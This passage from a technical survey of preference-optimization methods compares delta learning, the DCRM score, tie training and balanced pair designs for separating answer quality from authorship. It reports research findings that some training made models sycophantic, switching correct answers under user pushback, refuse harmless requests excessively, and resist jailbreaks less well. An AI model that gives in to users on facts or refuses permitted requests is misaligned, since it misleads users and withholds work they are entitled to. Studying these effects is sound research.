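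The best source of answers depended on the dataset. Magpie-Air contains answers from Llama-8B-Instruct, a stronger model than the ones in training, and most methods did best with those existing answers. UltraFeedback's answers were worse than what the models could already write, and most methods did best when the models' own answers replaced them. SFT on Magpie-Air's chosen answers raised Llama 8B Tülu 3's AlpacaEval 2 score from 18.1 to 23.0, while SFT on UltraFeedback's lowered it to 9.8.

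Which answers worked better also depended on β. For QRPO on Magpie-Air, the model's own answers worked better at β = 0.1, while the stronger model's answers gave the best result overall at β = 0.003. Matrenok and colleagues consider the smaller value too risky for a general-purpose model because it allows large and poorly controlled changes. This fits a limited version of the improbable-text reading, in which good text from elsewhere may require a larger change to the model and the developer must decide how much disruption the improvement justifies. Bilibili used β = 0.1, the value at which QRPO also worked better with the model's own text.

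None of these comparisons paired human text with the model's own and used authorship to decide which was preferred, but they do show that off-policy text alone is not enough to make DPO fail. The BridgeAlign variant that paired human documents with weakened copies suggests the same, since it trained on improbable human text without the losses seen with H-MPO.

### Telling improbable text from a shortcut

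In Bilibili's comparison, human authorship and high perplexity changed together. Researchers could separate them with four training conditions, either by making the same human refusals more probable without changing the text, or by keeping them improbable but arranging the data so that authorship doesn't predict the label.

| Chosen refusal | Rejected answer | Author reveals the label | Chosen text is improbable |
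|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Model's own | Yes | Yes |
| Human, after SFT on those refusals | Model's own, sampled before SFT | Yes | No |
| Human | Human | No | Yes |
| Model's own | Model's own | No | No |

If improbable text causes the damage, the model should refuse too many harmless requests in the first and third conditions. If an authorship shortcut causes it, these excessive refusals should appear in the first two. Excessive refusals in only the first condition would suggest that the two causes combine, perhaps because authorship cues are easiest to exploit when the chosen text is very different from the model's own style.

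The refusals would need to match in length, helpfulness and how specifically they address the request. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of a generic human apology for an effect of authorship or probability. In the second condition, SFT might teach the model to refuse too often, so researchers should measure refusals of harmless requests and the model's existing skills before and after DPO.

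Another test would take less work because it needs only the human refusals. Researchers could group them by perplexity, match the groups for content, and train a separate model on each group, using the model's own usual answers as the rejected ones. Authorship would distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones equally well in every group. If the damage rose with perplexity, improbable text would be the likely cause, and Bilibili could have kept the low-perplexity refusals. If the damage was the same in every group, the low-perplexity refusals would be no safer to use than the rest.

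## Pairing a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's

Some developers report large gains from labeling answers by authorship alone. In delta learning, a larger model writes all the chosen answers, a smaller model from the same family writes all the rejected ones, and nobody compares the two. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on such pairs matched the performance of a training recipe that used GPT-4o as a judge. The Allen Institute for AI then adopted the method for OLMo 3, its family of open models. Later experiments found that the gains don't always appear, and that the trained model can learn the larger model's bad habits along with its strengths.

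### What the hypothesis claims

According to the hypothesis, a model that already writes as well as the better of two answers can still improve by learning from the difference between them (the "delta"). SFT on the better answer would not improve the model and might make it worse, but training on the pair can teach the model to write better than that answer.

The density-ratio formula shows how this could work. Suppose 30% of chosen answers and 10% of rejected ones include an arithmetic check, and the model being trained already includes one in half of its answers. SFT would pull that rate down towards 30%. DPO would raise it, because checks are more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and at β = 1 the exact optimum is 79%.

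Geng and colleagues demonstrated the effect with bold headings, which are easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it is also an extreme case in which DPO amplified a trivial style feature.

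To test pairs that differ in general quality, researchers used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the smaller 3B model. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The average fell to 62.7 when the original model was instead trained on its own answers with SFT, and to 63.2 when it was trained to prefer the 3B model's answers. The gain is small, but it probably depended on which answers were preferred, since reversing the pairs lowered the average.

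### Replacing the judge in Tülu 3

The larger test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The original Tülu 3 recipe uses answers collected from strong models and scored by GPT-4o, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts, about 265,000 after removing duplicates, but took all the answers from two small models.

| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
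|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 72.5 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 36.1 |
| Tülu 3's judged pairs | 63.0 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 32.8 |

Qwen 2.5 3B scores 64.0 on IFEval, so the trained model can't have reached 78.6 by copying it. But Qwen 3B, which wrote the chosen answers, is stronger on MATH, where it scores 63.1, about twice the Tülu model's starting score of 31.2. Over a third of the gain in the average comes from AlpacaEval 2, which relies on a model judge, though the average still rises by more than four points without it.

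Geng and colleagues then varied the quality gap between the two models, using all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The trained model improved more as the gap between the two models' ratings grew, until the gap reached about 0.55 points, and then the gains levelled off. Improving the chosen answers helped until they reached the trained model's level, but added little beyond that.

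That seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. The two results are compatible if the poorer answers in Pan and colleagues' experiments were worse than what the model could already write.

Training the Tülu model on the 72B model's answers paired with the 32B or 14B model's answers made it worse than it was before training. Both the stronger and the weaker model's answers became less probable during training, and both were much better than the Tülu model's own, so DPO may have been suppressing good text.

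As a control, GPT-4o relabelled the pairs of Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers, and it agreed with the size-based label 80.5% of the time. Training on its labels gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels. This suggests that the perfect match between author and label had not seriously hurt training, since changing the label in about a fifth of the pairs did not help. However, which model wrote an answer still predicted its label in about four fifths of the pairs, so a model could have learned from source cues in both cases.

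### Use in OLMo 3

OLMo 3 Think is a version of OLMo 3 that reasons at length before answering. Few open reasoning models were available to supply a judge with a varied pool of answers, so its developers had Qwen3-32B write the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones for 200,000 prompts (*Olmo 3*, 2025). More SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers made the model worse, but DPO on the pairs improved many of its scores.

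| Benchmark | 32B model, before → after DPO | 7B model, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 → 70.7 | 57.6 → 62.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 → 81.9 | 67.8 → 75.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 → 78.6 | 43.9 → 50.6 |
| MMLU | 85.3 → 85.2 | 74.9 → 74.8 |
| IFEval | 83.9 → 80.6 | 77.9 → 75.9 |
| IFBench (following unfamiliar instructions) | 37.0 → 34.4 | 30.0 → 28.3 |

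Both models got worse at following precise instructions. Reinforcement learning then raised their IFEval scores to 89.0 and 88.2, so the released models don't show the decline.

OLMo 3 is a weaker test of the hypothesis than Tülu, because Qwen3-32B was often better than the models being trained. Qwen3-32B scores 90.2 on LiveCodeBench, for example. For the version of OLMo 3 that answers without long reasoning, the developers combined delta pairs with judged pairs and found that each improved on what the other achieved alone.

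### DCRM: useful difference against total difference

The gap that Geng and colleagues measured is an average over two authors. Huang and Goyal designed a score for individual pairs, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), which divides the useful difference between two answers by their total difference:

DCRM = [σ(r) − 0.5] / (e + p + 1)

Here r is a reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. The edit distance e is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other. The term p is the absolute difference between the two answers' log-probabilities under the reference model. The 1 prevents division by zero. DCRM is negative if the reward model scores the rejected answer higher.

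Suppose a model writes two answers with r = 0.03, e = 400 and p = 30. The numerator is σ(0.03) − 0.5 = 0.0075, so DCRM is 0.0075/431, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. If two different models had written the answers, e might be 540 and p 225. With the same gap in quality, DCRM would be 0.0075/766, or 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. These inputs are invented but typical of Huang and Goyal's data.

Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct were trained on each of five datasets separately, all built from the 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. DCRM is in units of 10⁻⁵, and the other scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

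| Who wrote the answers | What decided the label | Llama-2: DCRM | Llama-2: win rate (start: 12.6) | Llama-3.2: DCRM | Llama-3.2: win rate (start: 14.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Reward model | 4.54 | 22.4 | 7.53 | 22.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Reward model | 2.87 | 15.9 | 3.15 | 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Reward model | 1.59 | 15.5 | 1.68 | 19.4 |
| Gemma and Mistral | Reward model | 1.13 | 14.1 | 1.17 | 20.0 |
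| Gemma and Mistral | Author (Gemma chosen) | 0.43 | 13.3 | 0.44 | 10.3 |

Across these and other datasets, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate. But same-source pairs had an advantage besides their similarity, because the reward model picked them as the best and worst of five answers, while the mixed pairs had only one answer from each model.

The last two rows are a fairer comparison because they contain exactly the same answers. The reward model preferred Gemma's answer about 70% of the time. Always marking Gemma's answer as chosen reversed the labels on the remaining pairs and halved the average reward margin. Llama-3.2's win rate was 20.0 with the reward model's labels but 10.3 when Gemma's answer was always chosen, which was lower than before training. Across all the benchmarks, always choosing Gemma's answer left the two trained models worse than before training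 on six of eight scores.

Huang and Goyal also had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between each model's answers before and after training. For Llama-2, about half of these concerned relevant qualities such as helpfulness, whether the labels were decided by the reward model (53%) or by which model wrote each answer (52%). But the share that were improvements in a relevant quality fell from 29% with reward-model labels to 19% with authorship labels. The relevant changes were therefore more often for the worse with authorship labels, as they would be if those labels were wrong. The trained model's writing also reflected stylistic differences between the source models. Gemma, for example, used more emojis than Mistral.

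Developers can also use DCRM to choose pairs from a pool of existing answers. For Llama-3.2's own answers, picking the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the largest reward gap raised the win rate from 22.8 to 24.8. With Mistral's answers it rose from 19.4 to 21.7, and for Llama-2 from 15.5 to 17.4. Selecting among Llama-2's own answers gave it no improvement, perhaps because they were already so alike. Llama-3.2 improved most with the mixed Gemma and Mistral pairs, from 20.0 to 24.5, but DCRM selection had more answers to choose from there than the baseline.

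When Huang and Goyal dropped the reward term and chose only for similarity, Llama-2's win rate fell from 22.4 to 14.8. Small differences between the answers help only if they make the chosen answer better. DCRM also treats all rewriting as incidental, so a correct proof that shares no lines with a wrong one scores worse than a correct proof that differs from it by one line. The score also inherits any biases in the reward model.

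### Do models from one family share a style?

Fixed labels worked about as well as a judge's labels for two Qwen models, but much worse for Gemma and Mistral. A shared family style might explain the difference. When Reinhart and colleagues' classifier misidentified an author, it usually confused two sizes of the same model.

Geng and colleagues' mathematical analysis suggests why a shared style would help. They treat the trained model and the stronger and weaker models as simple classifiers, each represented by a direction in a high-dimensional space. Training moves the trained model towards the stronger model's direction and away from the weaker model's, so anything the stronger and weaker models have in common cancels.

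In their example, a model that is 80% accurate learns from the answers of two models that are 70% and 60% accurate. They prove that it will probably improve if the space has over 2,000 dimensions and training stops in time, but the improvement can be tiny. If the errors of all three models are unrelated, the first model can reach only about 80.2%, and longer training makes it less accurate than it was at the start. If the two weaker models err in the same direction as each other, the same gap in accuracy between them could raise the first model to about 87%.

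Models from the same family can still differ in the length and formatting of their answers. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. They also trained a classifier on eleven formatting features of answers to school mathematics problems, and it separated one pair of models with an AUC of 0.83 and another with an AUC of 1.00. In Geng and colleagues' own figures, their Qwen pairs were about as similar in content as Tülu 3's mixed pairs (0.115 and 0.117 on a measure based on text embeddings).

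Taking both answers from the same model family does not guarantee a useful difference between them. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) describes pairs from two ZeroSearch models, with the 7B model's answers chosen and the 3B model's rejected. Training Qwen3-8B on these pairs lowered its score on MuSiQue, a question-answering test, by 1.3 points.

Curci and colleagues' main experiment is a more serious challenge. They kept the prompts of a judged dataset but replaced its answer pairs, using Qwen3-4B's answers as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected. Six models gained an average of 2.2 points when trained on the original pairs and lost an average of 0.4 when trained on the replacements. OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.8 points from the judged data but lost an average of 0.1 across five same-family pairings.

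Geng and colleagues had reported the opposite for OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with delta pairs and to 54.8 with judged ones. Both studies used GSM8K, IFEval and TruthfulQA, and delta pairs raised those scores by 5 to 8 points in one study and by at most half a point in the other, so the choice of benchmarks can't explain the disagreement. The studies also differed in model size, the source of the pairs, and training settings.

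Curci and colleagues blame cues that reveal which model wrote an answer. When all the answers came from the same two models, the trained models learned to rank the training answers correctly far more often than with judged data, but without a matching gain on benchmarks. However, the pairs that replaced the judged data had different answers as well as different labels. When the researchers drew answers from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, three of four trained models did somewhat better. The gains stayed well below those from judged data, so a lack of variety in the models writing the answers is probably only part of the problem.

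### How reliable the quality gap has to be

The larger model's answer is often no better than the smaller model's. GPT-4o disagreed with the label favoring the larger model in a fifth of Geng and colleagues' pairs. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* checked such labels against known correct answers and found that both models were wrong in most pairs. Where the check showed a difference, the larger model had the better answer in 84.5–89.1% of tasks for AI agents, but in only about two thirds of reasoning problems.

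Correctness may not be the main thing models learn from such pairs. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used DPO to train Nemotron-8B on pairs of answers to 3,500 mathematics problems, with both answers in each pair written by Nemotron-4B. Nemotron-8B's score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% regardless of which answers were correct, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. Some of the gain must come from features of the answers other than correctness, or from the training itself.

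In the successful delta datasets, the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers is large on average, and the chosen answer is usually better. The reversed pairs and the 21 Qwen pairings both support this explanation for the datasets' success. Delta learning also differs in this respect from BridgeAlign's H-MPO, where a scoring model rated the rejected document higher in more than three quarters of pairs. The explanation fits less well with the safety experiment that used GPT-4o's answers as the chosen responses and the model's own as the rejected ones, since GPT-4o's should usually have been safer.

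### Harm that the benchmarks miss

The two models that write a pair can also differ in ways that ordinary benchmarks don't measure. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and then objected to their correct answers, for example by telling them to admit the mistake. OLMo-3-7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

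About half of the DPO data consisted of delta pairs, each matching an answer from Qwen3-32B with one from Qwen3-0.6B. Training on that half alone gave a rate of 35%, while training on the judged half produced a much smaller increase. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels on the delta pairs, the rate dropped to 0.6%. The prompts and answers were the same in both cases, so the difference came from which model's answers were labeled as chosen.

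Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models, using answers from other pairs of models within a family. The logarithm of the ratio between the rates at which the two models in a pair gave in explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates (R² = 0.76). They derived this measure from the same density ratio that makes the best implicit reward an author classifier. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect other differences that grow with size.

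The training data contained almost no conversations where a user corrected a fact, and the chosen answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones did. Filtering out the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't help. The trained model seems to have learned to resemble Qwen3-32B more broadly, and its behaviour changed even in situations that the pairs didn't cover. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did.

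Safety tests of the Tülu models gave partly similar results. Training with Qwen 3B's answers as chosen and Qwen 1.5B's as rejected lowered average resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect this happened because Qwen 3B is itself easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, scoring 57.6 compared with 71.1. But Llama 3B is harder to jailbreak than Llama 1B, and training on that pair still lowered resistance to 82.0. Training on Tülu 3's judged pairs lowered it to 79.1, so the shared prompts probably contributed.

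The evidence therefore supports two explanations for delta learning's reported success more strongly than it supports a shared family style. Delta learning can produce real gains when the difference in quality is large and mostly in the right direction, and the reported results omit some of the harm.

### When the chosen author is a person

In delta learning, a larger model writes the chosen answers and a smaller related model writes the rejected ones, so the habits they share cancel out. When a person writes the chosen answers and the model in training writes the rejected ones, the two are too different for the person's habits to cancel. In Geng and colleagues' geometric account, training moves the model away from its starting point and towards the person, which first produces a blend of the two. The blend includes everything the person does differently, good or bad, and longer training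 can carry the model past the person.

DCRM would be low for most pairs of a human answer and a model answer, even if the human answers were much better, because the two texts usually differ so much in log-probability.

Competent human writing should easily meet the one requirement that Geng and colleagues found for chosen answers, that they be about as good as the model's own. But the gap between a person and a model differs from the gap between a 3B model and a 1.5B one, because the person may be more original but less accurate, or better at dialogue but worse at following the prompt. Blank and colleagues' method suggests that, before training, a developer could measure how often the human writers and the model each show an unwanted habit, and expect DPO to push the model towards whichever habits are more common in the human text. Their 15 training runs used only model-written answers,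 so nobody yet knows how well the log-ratio would predict the effect of human-written ones.

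## Pair designs that separate quality from authorship

A model can learn from a stronger author even if none of that author's text appears in the pairs. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) compared three ways of training a reward model from demonstrations, which are examples of good answers. The most successful one paired a model's answers from after SFT on the demonstrations with its answers from before. Other researchers have paired drafts with edited versions, compared texts by the same kind of author, or added pairs with random labels. All these designs weaken some source cues, but most leave others in place or introduce new ones.

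### Three ways to use demonstrations

GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, so a stronger model again took the place of a human author. GPT-2 was trained on the harmlessness prompts from HH-RLHF, and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma was trained on the helpfulness prompts.

| Reward model | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Init-Demo | GPT-4's demonstrations | The initial model's |
| SFT-Demo | GPT-4's demonstrations | The fine-tuned model's |
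| Init-SFT | The fine-tuned model's | The initial model's |

Sun and van der Schaar expected the pairs with demonstrations to work badly, because GPT-4 and a small model differ in ways unrelated to quality, such as verb choice and formatting. A reward model could learn those differences instead of quality. To test this, they had the fine-tuned model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one each reward model scored highest. Separate public reward models then graded the selected answers. Those chosen using the Init-SFT reward model got the best grades, matching or beating those chosen using a reward model trained on ordinary preference data.

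The comparison with ordinary preference data was closer when GPT-4 was the judge. Answers selected by Init-SFT won 42% of the harmlessness comparisons and lost 23%, but won 32% of the helpfulness comparisons and lost 38%.

The density ratio from the DPO derivation suggests why Init-SFT worked. If each reward model learned its pairs perfectly, the three scores would satisfy

log (p_GPT-4 / p_initial) = log (p_GPT-4 / p_tuned) + log (p_tuned / p_initial)

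The left side is the Init-Demo score. The terms on the right are the SFT-Demo score, which covers what SFT failed to teach the model, and the Init-SFT score, which covers what SFT taught it. All the candidate answers came from the fine-tuned model, so habits unique to GPT-4 are of little use in choosing between them.

Init-SFT still rewards any habit the model copied from GPT-4 during SFT, and the classifier experiments by Sun, Yin and colleagues showed how readily models pick up such habits. Each answer's label also still depends only on its source, although the two sources are now versions of the same model.

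In the same study, plain DPO on confounded pairs beat DPO on ordinary preference data in both tasks. The confounded pairs used GPT-4's demonstrations as the chosen answers and the initial model's own answers as the rejected ones. GPT-4 was so much better than GPT-2 or a small Gemma that the labels were probably nearly always right. The ordinary pairs also had weaker chosen answers, since SFT on those answers alone barely improved the models. The comparison is therefore better evidence that good chosen answers help than that labeling by source is harmless.

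SPIN trains on the same kind of pairs as SFT-Demo. It improved on SFT in the helpfulness task but not in the harmlessness task. There, the demonstrations scored 1.70 on a public reward model, the model after SFT scored 1.79, and three rounds of SPIN scored between 1.75 and 1.77. Picking the best of 50 answers with Init-SFT scored 2.33 but takes far more computation per prompt.

### Limiting what the classifier can see

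A follow-up, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026), describes a method called PARED, which still compares demonstrations with the model's answers but leaves most of the demonstrations' wording out of the classifier's input. The classifier uses eight numbers per answer: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, length, and the mix of topics. Its score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the classifier keeps training on the model's latest answers.

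GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The win rates compare each trained version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the original model, excluding ties.

| Training | From the original model | After SFT on the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 79.0% |
| DPO, demonstrations over the model's own answers | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the judge's scores alone | 72.4% | 73.8% |
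| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

DPO from the original model made no clear difference, unlike in the 2024 study. The starting model was much more capable than the one in that study, so it may have had less to gain from a crude contrast with a stronger author. After SFT, the same kind of contrast gave a good result, but only three points above SFT alone. This fits the improbable-text explanation, since SFT makes the demonstrations more probable before DPO begins.

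PARED can't reward a stock phrase directly, but it can reward length, which is one of its eight features, and Wiliński and colleagues found that a model could exploit this. The method also needs a judge, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma that supplies the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Simply maximizing those scores after SFT made the model worse than SFT alone, so the demonstrations did contribute information about how much weight each feature deserved.

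### Human edits of a model's draft

When an editor improves a draft, most of the wording stays the same, and the shared wording cannot explain why one version is better. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* describes reward models trained on such pairs, from a set of 1,282 with some held back for testing. Models wrote the paragraphs, and professional writers edited them, making about eight changes per passage. The edited version is always the better one, and each version also has a quality score from 1 to 10.

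The best reward model learned more than whether an editor had changed the text. When the researchers applied the edits to unseen drafts one at a time, each edit raised the median score by about 0.2, although the training data contained only unedited and fully edited versions. Nine professional writers ranked sets of three passages: a first draft, a randomly selected machine edit, and the best of up to 20 machine edits as scored by the reward model. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58 respectively, where 1 is best.

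Edited pairs still have a source cue, because every chosen paragraph contains some human wording and every rejected one contains none. A model also can't learn from them about writing much better than an edited draft. To score professional prose, the researchers had to add 180 human-written paragraphs. They gave each paragraph by an award-winning author a 10 and each published paragraph by a student on a writing programme a 7.5. They based these scores on who wrote the text, so it is partly circular that the retrained model scored award-winning authors above every language model.

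Line edits may not teach much about plot. On a benchmark by Xia and colleagues, the edit-trained reward model picked the best of four stories 24.0% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Line edits are also expensive to collect because experts have to make them. Even ranking finished passages cost $100 for every ten sets.

### Human texts ranked by readers

If people wrote both answers, a model can't lower its loss by learning to recognize human prose. Online fiction supplies such pairs without new annotation, because readers have already voted. *LitBench* (2025) contains 43,827 training pairs of Reddit stories in which the chosen story has more upvotes. In its test set of 2,480 pairs, every story has at least 10 upvotes, and the two counts differ by at least a quarter of the higher one. The training stories date from before 2023, so few can have come from chatbots. The test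 stories are newer, and some of their authors may have used chatbots.

Xia and colleagues built about 6,000 pairs from stories on the Chinese site Douban. They matched stories by genre or by the column they appeared in, had GPT-4o write a premise that fitted both, and marked the story with more readers as chosen. Matching by column also keeps the individual author fixed. Popularity is an imperfect label, because a story can gain readers through its title or release time.

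These pairs teach a model what readers prefer among human stories, but not how to avoid its own faults, since none of its writing appears in them. Another design by Xia and colleagues compares two models' continuations of the same story. Only one model can see how the human author continued it, and that model's version is the chosen one because it can borrow the author's ideas. The researchers checked the assumption that this version would be better on only 20 pairs.

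They trained their reward model on about 100,000 pairs from all these methods. Roughly 10,000 were guided continuations, and about 30,000 paired a human story with a machine rewrite that changed a limited part, such as the ending. A model had judged the remaining pairs. The better version of the reward model was right on 75.0% of the story benchmark, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o. No experiment measured each design's contribution separately, and the pairs with rewritten stories still confounded quality with authorship. However, the reward model also did well at choosing among 16 stories by a single Llama model, where recognizing human prose would not have helped.

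### Two decodings of one model

A developer can also generate both answers with the same model and change only the way it picks words. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) did this for one-sentence summaries in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*. The chosen summaries came from beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step and ends with a highly probable one. The rejected summaries came from random sampling, where a higher temperature makes improbable words appear more often. For the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the researchers set the temperature to 5, which makes the output close to random.

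The table gives GPT-J's results on Reddit posts. AlignScore automatically measures whether a summary is faithful to its source. "Greedy" means choosing the most probable word at each step.

| Chosen summary | Rejected summary | AlignScore after DPO (before: 89.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | Temperature 5 | 91.6 |
| Greedy | Temperature 5 | 90.6 |
| Temperature 5 | Beam search | 87.6 |
| Beam search | Greedy | 52.0 |
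| Preferred by people | Not preferred by people | 88.1 |

Training the model to prefer beam search summaries over greedy ones severely degraded the model. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the heavy overlap between the two kinds of summary. Razin and colleagues saw a related failure when both answers in a pair were refusals.

Human evaluation supports the method less strongly than AlignScore does. People preferred its summaries to those from DPO on human preferences 51% of the time. This rate doesn't measure how often people would prefer either method overall, because the 100 cases were selected so that each method had the higher AlignScore in half of them. The method raised AlignScore from 87.9 to 92.1 for Mistral-7B, but only from 84.9 to 85.3 for Llama-2-7B.

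One model wrote all the text, but the label still depends on the source, which is now the decoding method. The density ratio then favours text to which the model already assigns high probability, so training mostly makes the model more predictable. That helps in summarization if the most probable summary is faithful. But over three rounds of training, the summaries copied more and more from the posts, and one ended up close to the post's title. In fiction, favouring predictable text could easily make the writing worse.

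### Ties with random labels

A developer can leave a cue in the existing pairs and add new pairs in which following it doesn't help. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues call this tie training in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (2026). A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in some irrelevant feature. The developer flips a coin to decide which answer to mark as chosen and leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

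For small margins, they derive a simple formula for how strongly DPO learns a feature. If the feature is unrelated to the others, its weight is

weight = (2/β) × (average difference between chosen and rejected) / (average squared difference)

In ties, the differences cancel on average because the labels are random, but their squares do not. Ties therefore increase the denominator for the irrelevant feature without adding to the numerator. They don't affect the denominator for quality, because the two answers don't differ in quality. If ordinary pairs make up a share α of the data, ties multiply the weight of the irrelevant feature by

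αλ / [αλ + (1 − α)σ²]

where λ is the average squared difference in ordinary pairs and σ² is the same quantity in ties. With 30% ties that differ five times as much by this measure, the weight falls to 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32% of its original value.

This approximation fails at large margins, which pairs of human and model text quickly reach. But the exact loss gives a similar result in the earlier example with a style feature and a quality feature. If 30% of the pairs are ties that differ in style, the best reward for style drops from 4.39 to about 1.5, and the reward for quality drops from 0.41 to about 0.3. The style reward is still larger, but by a factor of about five instead of eleven.

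The effect on training could matter more. With ties, a pair that style alone ranks correctly keeps a weight of about 18% instead of 1.2%, so the model can continue learning about quality from it.

More ordinary pairs would not have this effect, since Moya and colleagues prove that an irrelevant feature keeps its weight even with unlimited data.

One test of the method used a language model that chose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size and number of employees were only correlated with quality in the training data.

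| Irrelevant features in the test | Accuracy, ordinary pairs | Accuracy, with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Go along with quality, as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| No longer go along with quality | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Point to the worse hotel | 64.2% | 86.7% |

This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but hotels with listed attributes are much simpler than prose. Moya and colleagues say that finding good ties at scale is an open problem, though approximate ties also work. To reduce an authorship cue, the ties would have to pair human answers with model answers of equal quality. Some datasets already contain candidates: Argilla's judge scored about 4,000 of the orca_dpo_pairs as ties, and BridgeAlign's scoring model gave equal scores to roughly 14,000 pairs of human and Qwen documents. But if a judge favours model prose, some human texts in its ties will be better than the model texts they are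 paired with, and random labels would teach the model to ignore that difference.

### A balanced design in numbers

Balancing adjusts the mix of labels instead of the text, so that authorship doesn't predict which answer is better, even if the answers are still easy to attribute. Suppose a judge compares a human answer with a model answer for each of 1,000 prompts and prefers the human answer 800 times.

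| | Human answers | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judged better (chosen) | 800 | 200 |
| Judged worse (rejected) | 200 | 800 |

The correlation between author and label is (800 × 800 − 200 × 200)/1,000², or 0.6. A model that used only authorship could order 80% of the pairs correctly, and its best margin would be log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

To balance the set, the developer keeps all 200 pairs that the model won and a random 200 of the 800 that the human won. Human and model answers are now each chosen 200 times and rejected 200 times. The correlation between authorship and being chosen is zero, knowing the author predicts the chosen answer with 50% accuracy, and the best margin from authorship alone is log(0.5/0.5) = 0. A punctuation habit found in 90% of human answers and 10% of model answers would now appear in half of the chosen answers and half of the rejected ones, provided it didn't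 affect the judge's choices.

Balancing discards 600 of the 1,000 pairs. The developer could instead keep them all and count each human win as a quarter of a pair, which removes the correlation equally well.

Same-source pairs are not a substitute. Adding 500 pairs of human answers and 500 pairs of model answers increases each cell in the original table by 500 and lowers the correlation to 0.3. But none of the new pairs compares a human answer with a model answer, so the best reward for human authorship is still 1.39. The extra pairs do help, though, because both answers in each pair have the same source, so the model has to learn something other than authorship to rank them correctly.

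A developer should match the average margin by which human and model answers win, as well as the number of wins. Moya and colleagues show that an irrelevant feature can gain weight through its correlation with quality, even when it is equally common in chosen and rejected answers. Suppose human answers win by two points of quality and model answers by one. In the paper's equations, equal numbers of the two kinds of pair then produce a penalty for human authorship worth half a point of quality, which gives both kinds the same margin of 1.5 points.

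The balance also has to hold within each type of prompt. If the human answer is chosen for every fiction prompt and the model's answer for every programming prompt, the totals can be equal, but authorship still predicts every label within each type. DPO can learn that pattern because it can learn a different preference for each type of prompt.

BridgeAlign's scoring model rated the human document higher in about 33,000 pairs and Qwen's higher in about 163,000, so a balanced set would have about 66,000 pairs, with 33,000 from each group. Balancing wouldn't correct bias in the scoring model, because if it rated Qwen's prose too highly, some of the 33,000 pairs kept from Qwen's group would be ones in which readers preferred the human document.

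### What each design leaves behind

The table includes weakened copies, which BridgePO used, and ranked answers from the model itself, which produced the safest models in *More is Less*. A developer with a large pool of candidate pairs could also use DCRM to pick those with the highest ratio of quality difference to total difference.

| Design | What stays the same within a pair | Cue that can remain | Main cost |
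|---|---|---|---|
| Model after SFT over model before SFT | The underlying model | Habits copied during SFT | Demonstrations and an SFT run |
| Expert edit over draft | Most of the wording | Traces of the editor | Professional labour |
| Popular human story over less popular one | The kind of author | Titles, timing and passing tastes | Texts that already have readers |
| Continuation guided by human text over unguided one | The premise | Ideas or phrases from the human text | Human originals |
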